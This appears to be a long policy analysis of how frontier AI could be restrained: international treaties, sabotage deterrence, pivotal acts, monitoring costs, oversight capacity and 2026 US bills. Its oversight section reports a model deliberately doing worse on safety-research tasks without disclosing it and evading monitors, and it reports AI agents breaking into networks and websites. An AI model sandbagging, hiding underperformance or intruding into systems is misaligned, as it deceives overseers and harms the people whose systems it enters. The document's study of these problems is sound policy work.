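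States may not provide worldwide enforcement even if Bostrom is right that the world needs it. He points out that the superpowers managed only limited disarmament despite living with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades.

### A treaty backed by force

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that humans would go extinct if anyone, anywhere, used current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

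Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It has four main rules:

1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the illustrative training run.
2. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
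3. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
4. Researchers may not work on algorithms that advance AI towards superintelligence.

Sixteen of the illustrative chips would take about two and a half years to perform 10^24 operations, so one hidden group of that size would pose little threat by itself. A cheater would have to hide many such groups and make them work together.

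The treaty would apply export controls to countries that didn't join. If a state or company still worked towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The main text doesn't mention airstrikes. Abecassis has compared the proposal to defensive military coalitions that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

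Scher and colleagues want worldwide enforcement because partial restraint gains little time. They estimate that an American pause would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They admit that the political will doesn't exist, but expect it to appear if leaders believe that the risk of extinction is even 10%. Trump's opposition at Shenzhen to global rules suggests that he doesn't believe the risk is that high. A coalition of the two strongest powers could probably coerce most small states, but if Russia refused to join, the coalition would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

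### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different route with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no major power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with physical strikes on data centres. Knowing this, neither would seek dominance. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It requires that rivals can see each other's projects, can damage the facilities, believe each other's threats, and share an understanding of what would provoke an attack.

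Jason Ross Arnold disputes the first requirement in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. False alarms are also dangerous. If one large project in 20 is a bid for superintelligence, and an intelligence agency flags 90% of those bids but also 10% of the harmless projects, about two-thirds of its alarms will be false, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects.

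Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without inspections. The state could threaten other targets until it got inspections, but that would be closer to blackmail than to the defensive sabotage MAIM describes.

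The facilities are easier to find than the research. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. A developer can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. If a project needs a year's work and a rival sets it back three months every six months, it still finishes in 18 months. MIRI adds that physical strikes would also have to hit enough hardware to matter, and that they could escalate because they are open attacks.

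Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage doesn't have to stop a project to be useful. A developer that expects attacks must spend money on protection instead of research, and may choose less threatening methods. This is a weaker claim than saying that the threat of sabotage would deter developers. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

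Fear of nuclear war might stop a leader from carrying out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States said in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If they considered such a war twice as bad as domination, and an attack would reduce the chance of domination by 20 percentage points, attacking would make sense only if it raised the chance of nuclear war by less than 10 points. If the attack merely delayed the Americans, and so reduced the chance of domination by 5 points, the limit would be 2.5 points.

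Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq or Syria when Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. These cases suggest that states do use force to stop a dangerous technology, but mainly against countries that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

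The last requirement is a shared line that developers must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully automated AI research, because AI systems that design their own successors could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no time to respond, and that developers will automate research gradually, with no obvious moment when they cross the line. Hendrycks and Khoja cite forecasts that the process would take months to years. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line, since nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid even though the US government has never said exactly what would provoke retaliation. That example is only partly reassuring, because an attack on a power grid is unmistakable, whereas a company that automates another tenth of its research may look much as it did the month before.

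MIRI would move the threshold for enforcement to something easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. But states would then have to threaten force over activities that most governments now encourage.

### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations in a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, a state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than

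V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D the destruction if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. If I is negligible and π is 10%, the prize must be worth nine times the destruction. As π approaches zero, no prize is large enough, so each side can safely wait.

The model assumes that the first state to build and control human-level AI dominates everyone else, which makes waiting unsafe. A state that waits also suffers if the leader loses control of its AI. Both possibilities give a state reasons to race or attack that it wouldn't have in a nuclear standoff.

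The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a leader would necessarily dominate, since rivals might steal its model or keep nuclear weapons that the AI couldn't disable. If they are right, waiting is safer and sabotage is less necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, because a state would attack a project before it succeeded. That answers some of the comparisons with nuclear deterrence, but the attacked state might still retaliate.

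The United States could also adopt a policy of deterring the sabotage on which MAIM relies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that it commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure.

### Could a company stop everyone else?

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI once considered whether a careful developer could use its own AI to stop all the others, which they called a "pivotal act". Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines it as a single, large act sufficient to turn humanity away from a dangerous path. Yudkowsky's best-known example, in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the kind of chip that trains most AI models. He meant it to show how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a recommended plan.

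Critch objected in an earlier post that the intention itself does harm. If a company plans to take control of everyone else's computers, its rivals have good reason to race against it, refuse to cooperate or try to stop it first. Critch would rather have many people and institutions bring about the change through separate acts. This would be harder to coordinate, but nobody would have to take such extreme risks.

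*AGI Ruin*, which appeared about two months after Critch's first post, contains a possible answer. It argues that if a careful developer merely refrains from building a dangerous system, a less careful one will soon build it, so something has to stop them all. This supports urgency, but it doesn't show that a company should be the one to stop them. MIRI's own treaty proposal assigns that job to governments.

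Hendrycks and Khoja's argument makes Critch's objection more serious. They say states could consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence an act of war, so a company known to be planning a pivotal act could provoke an attack on its own country.

A company would also lack most of what a state uses to enforce rules. It has no legal authority to break into other people's computers. The main American hacking law exempts authorised intelligence work by government agencies, but a company can't authorise itself. It also has no armed force to stop the state where its data centres stand from sending in police or cutting off the power. Many employees would have to help or keep quiet, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could reverse a board decision within days. The company would also need its government's permission or have to act before officials noticed, since Anthropic disabled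 two models within hours of receiving a letter.

A very capable AI might make up for a company's missing staff and skills, but the task would still be enormous. Even with an independent 99% chance of disabling each of 300 data centres, the company would have only a 5% chance of disabling them all. It would then have to stop people from rebuilding them. A true superintelligence might have much better odds, but the company would first have to be sure it could control it. If a developer got that far ahead, its government would probably take over the project or work with it, and worldwide enforcement would become the state's decision.

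### Monitoring data centres or every computer

The cost of worldwide monitoring depends mostly on the size of the smallest computer that needs watching. If only large data centres matter, there may be a few hundred to watch. For example, 300 sites with an average of 50,000 H100-equivalents each would hold 15 million, the world's total in January 2026. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all times takes about ten people per site, or 3,000 in all, slightly more than the IAEA's whole staff. At $300,000 a year each, including equipment, they would cost $900 million a year, or 0.2% of the price of 15 million H100s at $30,000 each.

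The world's chip stock has grown since January, and a real system would also need to track chips and search for hidden sites. Even if these made the cost several times higher, it would still be small for the governments involved. The main obstacle at this scale is getting every government to admit inspectors.

Monitoring every capable computer would be a very different task. An inspector who needed two hours per machine could check about 850 a year, so checking just 1% of a billion computers once a year would take nearly 12,000 inspectors, and any given illegal machine would still have a 99% chance of escaping inspection that year. Monitoring software could cover far more computers, but anyone with the skill to train a model could probably remove it.

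For threats that anyone could carry out, Bostrom imagines monitoring people instead. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. At a hypothetical $140 per person per year, monitoring 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion annually. That is less than 1% of world output, but well over a thousand times the cost of the data-centre inspectors. Bostrom doesn't claim that today's AI requires such a system.

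As training needs less hardware, monitoring only data centres will gradually become inadequate. The table shows how many years it would take before a model as capable as the one from the illustrative run, which needs 161,000 chips today, could be trained in 90 days on much less hardware. The second rate is a guess that assumes governments partly succeed in restricting research.

| Hardware needed | If efficiency triples every year | If it grows 1.5 times a year |
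|---|---|---|
| 7,000 chips, roughly the smallest site satellites can reliably find | 2.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 16 chips, the treaty's limit outside monitored facilities | 8.4 years | 23 years |
| One chip | 11 years | 30 years |

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, far fewer than own a computer. Without limits on research, they warn, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think doing so would be wrong.

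The change could also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would. If someone published the weights of a dangerous model, inspecting a few hundred sites would immediately become inadequate, because anyone with a suitable server could run the model.

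### Why a government might not try

A government that tried to impose limits everywhere would bear a large burden, while every other country would share the benefits. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would hurt industry and financial markets, sacrifice useful AI abilities and end the United States' lead. Each state would also like others to pay for the inspections and take the military risks.

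The risk of war is the strongest reason for caution about enforcement, but leaders can't avoid that risk just by declining to enforce anything, because a race carries it too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that if other countries feared an American AI that could threaten their survival, they might be tempted to attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

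Governments may prefer policies that don't require them to coerce a nuclear power. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. A government can start on such measures on its own, but they would offer little protection if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence built by anyone would kill everyone.

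Democratic governments would also have to defend enforcement in their own courts. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same free-speech questions about work that thousands of people do openly. Inspecting large commercial data centres would be much easier to defend in court than searching private computers without a warrant.

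### The danger of entrenched power

A system strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project could also help whoever ran it stay in power. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, no independent country would be left to show a better way. He also notes that one superpower could in principle stabilise the world by imposing its will on everyone else, which would solve the enforcement problem but maximise the danger of capture.

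Governments might build the surveillance system in advance and promise to use it only in an emergency. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government would only have to switch the system on. He would partly remedy this by requiring several independent parties to approve any use and by showing officials only the information they need. Building such a system carefully in calm times might also be safer than letting frightened governments improvise one after a disaster.

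Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, because it centralises AI hardware and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious argument if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is decades away, the treaty would concentrate power immediately to prevent a later concentration that might never happen.

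The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, and would help decide when AI had become safe enough to lift the restrictions. Until then, anyone in a member country who wanted to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from the authorities of a coalition led by the two countries. Both might therefore be tempted to keep the restrictions after the danger had passed. A fixed expiry date would limit this, but developers willing to wait would then know when the restrictions would end.

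## How would more capable AI change oversight and its institutions?

Better AI will help regulators and intelligence agencies as well as developers, but not equally. It also shortens the time between new models, while courts and legislatures still work at much the same speed.

### What overseers gain

Much of oversight is reading, which AI does quickly. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for intrusions. At ten minutes per run, one person would need almost 12 years of full-time work to read them all. If an AI reviewer caught all six runs with intrusions and wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, inspectors would have to read about 147 runs, which would take three days. The same approach could work for code and incident reports, and for an agency as small as CAISI it could save more labour than a larger budget would buy.

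The agency would still need a legal right to the records. It would also have to trust the AI model reviewing them, which would probably come from one of the companies it oversees. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, compared with 16% when the same kind of work was described as improving capabilities. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An agency could protect itself by using models from several companies and planting known faults to see which ones each model finds.

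AI may also help inspectors check secret work. A human inspector who has read a rival's code can't forget it. An AI inspector could read the code on a sealed computer, answer one agreed question, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit, and then be deleted. Both sides would first need to be confident that nobody had tampered with it.

More capable AI could help intelligence agencies learn more about developers without anyone's consent, by breaking into their networks. On 1 December UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. But the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so an agency could afford thousands of attempts.

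In October, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the intrusion had not exposed model weights or source code, and that Cathedral was overstating the risk. A regulator might learn from internal messages that a manager had overridden a safety warning. However, criminals and foreign governments can use the same tools, and an American agency can't lawfully hack an American company merely to see what it is doing.

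The agencies also depend on the developers for these tools. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* relayed reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations, possibly with help from several Anthropic employees working at the agency.

### What developers gain

Developers use AI to speed up their own research. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped tune the chips it runs on and made one part of the chips' work over 20% faster, as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports.

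The evaluation group METR measured AI progress by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, rather than by lines of code, since a company can write a lot of code without building a better model. Using figures that OpenAI published in November, METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The figures cover only one company's models, tested on that company's own code, and a lower loss doesn't correspond closely to new abilities.

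Developers can also keep their strongest models to themselves. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted in Transformer, says Anthropic was using Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew of it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype the company never meant to release. An agency that works with released models will therefore often have weaker tools than the company it is checking.

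Successful AI developers also gain political influence. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of US wealth is in those shares. A president who stopped a leading developer might therefore damage millions of people's savings. Transformer reports that ten administration officials may hold up to $43.8 million of stock in SpaceX or xAI.

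Better AI helps overseers most where the law already gives them access. An agency entitled to a developer's logs and internal models could use better AI to check far more of them with the same staff. CAISI has no such right, so most of the benefit goes to the developers.

### When models arrive faster than reviews

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in early July, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by mid-November, which is a new model every nine or ten weeks. An American export licence took almost as long in 2025, at 62 days on average. Judge Lin's final ruling for Anthropic came six months after the president's order against the company. A developer releasing a model every 60 days would release about three during a case of that length.

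The models also differ a great deal. GPT-5.6 never got through UK AISI's hardest network, but GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, always did. A regulator that had just finished evaluating GPT-5.6 would have learned little about GPT-6 Astra.

If a review always lasts W days and a developer finishes a model every T days, it has an average of W ÷ T models under review at any time. The table uses a 30-day review, five developers and six testers for each model.

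| Days between one developer's models | Models under review at once | Testers needed | Share that 15 testers can finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.8 | 5 | 100% |
| 60 | 2.5 | 15 | 100% |
| 30 | 5 | 30 | 50% |
| 15 | 10 | 60 | 25% |

The effect of unfinished reviews depends on whether developers can launch without them. Suppose models arrive every 30 days and the agency has 15 testers. If developers may launch once the deadline passes, half the models are released without a completed review. If they have to wait, the queue grows by 2.5 models a month, and after six months a newly finished model faces a six-month wait.

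In a blueprint published on 2 June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI be required to evaluate the most capable models before release but have no power to block them. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could launch without penalty. Khan (2026) objects in *DEMOCRATIC GOVERNANCE OF FRONTIER AI* that such a review binds only if CAISI can finish in time, so it is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission to launch.

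American drug regulation once had the same weakness. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the company applied unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the reviewer Frances Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so a company now has to wait until the FDA approves the drug.

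Agencies can use AI to test faster too. If testing time and the interval between models both halve, an agency needs no more staff than before. But federal agencies must normally invite public comment before they change a binding rule, and courts must hear both sides. These steps take time because people need time to object, and better software won't remove that need.

### From Mythos to the autumn

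According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Trump administration mostly dealt with AI safety before April 2026 by trying to override state laws. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities on 7 April. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that within weeks the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, was talking about safety reviews like those for drugs, and colleagues had to retract the idea of an "FDA for AI". By the end of June the administration had created a voluntary review and briefly forced two models offline.

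Congress also started quickly. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The same day, another bipartisan pair introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). OpenAI had admitted its models' part in the Hugging Face attack only two days earlier, so the attack can't have prompted the FRONTIER Act, though it may have drawn more attention to it.

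The pace then slowed. In early September, journalists revealed that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in May. OpenAI's officials had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. The Senate was in recess until the 14th, according to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

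The executive branch reached the September accord with six companies and set up its Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Eight months after Mythos, Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law.

### Do disasters produce laws?

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that regulation tends to stall and then advance in short bursts, often because something frightening has happened. Bullock expects that a future scare could suddenly bring CAISI much more support. There is some evidence for this view from other industries.

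| Shock | What Congress did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A poisonous medicine kills over 100 Americans, 1937 | Required companies to show that drugs are safe before sale | 9 months |
| Two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon, 1956 | Created the Federal Aviation Agency | 2 years |
| Enron collapses after accounting fraud, 2001 | Tightened company audits | 8 months |
| Hackers shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline, 2021 | Required reports of serious cyber incidents | 10 months |
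| Equifax loses data on 147 million people, 2017 | Made credit freezes free but passed no general data-security law | None passed |

These cases are famous, so they make it seem that shocks lead to laws more often than they do. They also show that a shock is most likely to lead to a law when a bill is ready. Reformers had been pressing Congress for a new drug law since 1933, and the poisonings helped them get it passed.

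A law passed quickly can also leave difficult definitions unsettled. The cyber-incident act passed in 2022, but Khan notes that four years later the United States still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. The AI bills depend on similar terms, such as "critical safety incident".

The events of 2026 only partly fit the theory. The shocks led to drafts, orders and promises, but no statute. Nobody died in them, however, so they may have been too small to test the theory. Congress now has several bills to choose from if a worse accident happens.

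### The employees' letter

On 28 July employees of frontier developers published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. The signatories argue that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

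On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total later reached 1,324. Signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind head of safety Anca Dragan. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of employees based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Mowshowitz notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

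Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Their support strengthens the evidence that the companies would at least discuss a mechanism, though it makes the letter less convincing as evidence of a staff revolt. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

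Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for playing down the danger of extinction. According to The AI Daily Brief, other critics called it an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour, naive about China, and a request for Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The last objection doesn't address the letter's point about competition, but it has some force because OpenAI paused some development on its own that summer.

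The White House is not known to have answered formally, though Altman told reporters he had discussed the need for pacing with its officials. The September accord covers each company's internal controls but does not address a common pace. President Trump opposed global rules for AI in November. The legislators who led the drafting of the California, New York and Illinois laws responded more warmly. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the developers to pace their work together.

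### Three bills in Congress

The letter's idea reached Congress in the SAFE AI Act, a draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

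| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block it | Needs approval first | Government can block it |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Set through licensing | Set by government |
| Link it mainly mends | Verifying | Legal reach | Seeing, verifying and imposing a cost |

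The SAFE AI Act would go furthest because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, a stage that current American law barely covers. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. They would also face civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

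Its weakness is that most measures would start after 18 months, by which time a developer that releases a model every 60 days would have released about nine. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost at once.

The FRONTIER Act has changed a lot from the draft it came from, which would have given CAISI $100 million a year and barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Bullock considered that draft the best federal framework yet but thought blocking state regulation made it harmful on balance. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft defined reportable incidents more broadly than the state laws because it didn't require anyone to have been hurt. But the definition left out a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Obernolte, who co-wrote the July bill, has not formally joined the revised one.

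Anthropic, by contrast, narrowed the government powers it proposed. In June it called for a testing regime, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. But a draft bill it circulated in Congress in the autumn would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

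### Verifiers, public ownership and an international body

Licensed private verifiers would fix verification, the second link in enforcement. Under the June draft, they would go further than the auditors in Illinois by judging whether a company's safety plan was adequate as well as whether the company followed it. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, argues that good tests don't exist yet and that a market for verifiers would attract the money and talent to invent them. Khan replies that private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for the government to handle. With about five frontier developers, government testers could start sooner and wouldn't be paid by the companies they judged.

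Government evaluators who work inside a company would also help the government learn about unreleased models, since they could see the models and ask staff about them. An agency would have to rotate these evaluators, or they might come to think like the company's staff. It would probably have to recruit many of them from the developers, and Khan recommends cooling-off periods and rules that keep evaluators away from their former employers' models.

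Public ownership would give the government influence without a court order. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax that major AI companies would pay with 50% of their stock, and Altman has reportedly suggested that OpenAI could give the government shares voluntarily. A large shareholder can question the directors and vote to replace them. But a government that earned money from a developer's growth would have another reason not to use its influence to slow the developer down.

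The government could also take over frontier development or run it jointly with the companies. Officials would then know what the laboratory was doing and could stop it directly, but outsiders would have far less chance of checking the officials. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 leaves open even nationalisation as a way to manage superintelligence.

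An international body would help mainly with verification. It could compare evidence from several countries and make it harder for a government to dismiss a rival's accusation. It couldn't punish the United States or China itself, so it would need members willing to act on what it found.

### What voters want, and the case against stronger powers

American voters seem to favour restraint. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Hashim and colleagues also report a poll by their own publication in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, so the polls don't show that people would accept lower share prices or change their vote over AI.

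Opponents of stronger powers cite those costs and the danger that China would overtake a country that slowed down. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner defends the voluntary approach by arguing that CAISI's agreements already give officials early warning about new models. That was a reasonable description of the tests, but early warning didn't stop the summer's intrusions, which began during the developers' own testing.

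A better objection is that nobody knows how to measure some of the dangers. Khan notes that no accepted test exists for loss of control or for AI that improves itself. Without such tests, a licensing agency might approve whatever the companies' experts recommended, or refuse models on instinct. Strict requirements could also protect the largest developers from competition, because a start-up would have to pay for audits and reviews just as it reached the frontier.

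Some critics worry more about the government than the companies. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the voluntary order of June a mistake because it prepared the way for licensing and kept the details classified. Ball had joined OpenAI by late July and signed the employees' letter, so it is possible to want tools for slowing AI and still distrust licensing. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry somewhat more plausible. An official with power over licences could punish a company for its opinions and give a technical reason that judges would hesitate to question.

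But the danger of abuse exists even without a licensing law. One evening in June, the Commerce Department used a statute written for exports to take two of Anthropic's models offline. A licensing law could require published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal, none of which Anthropic received.
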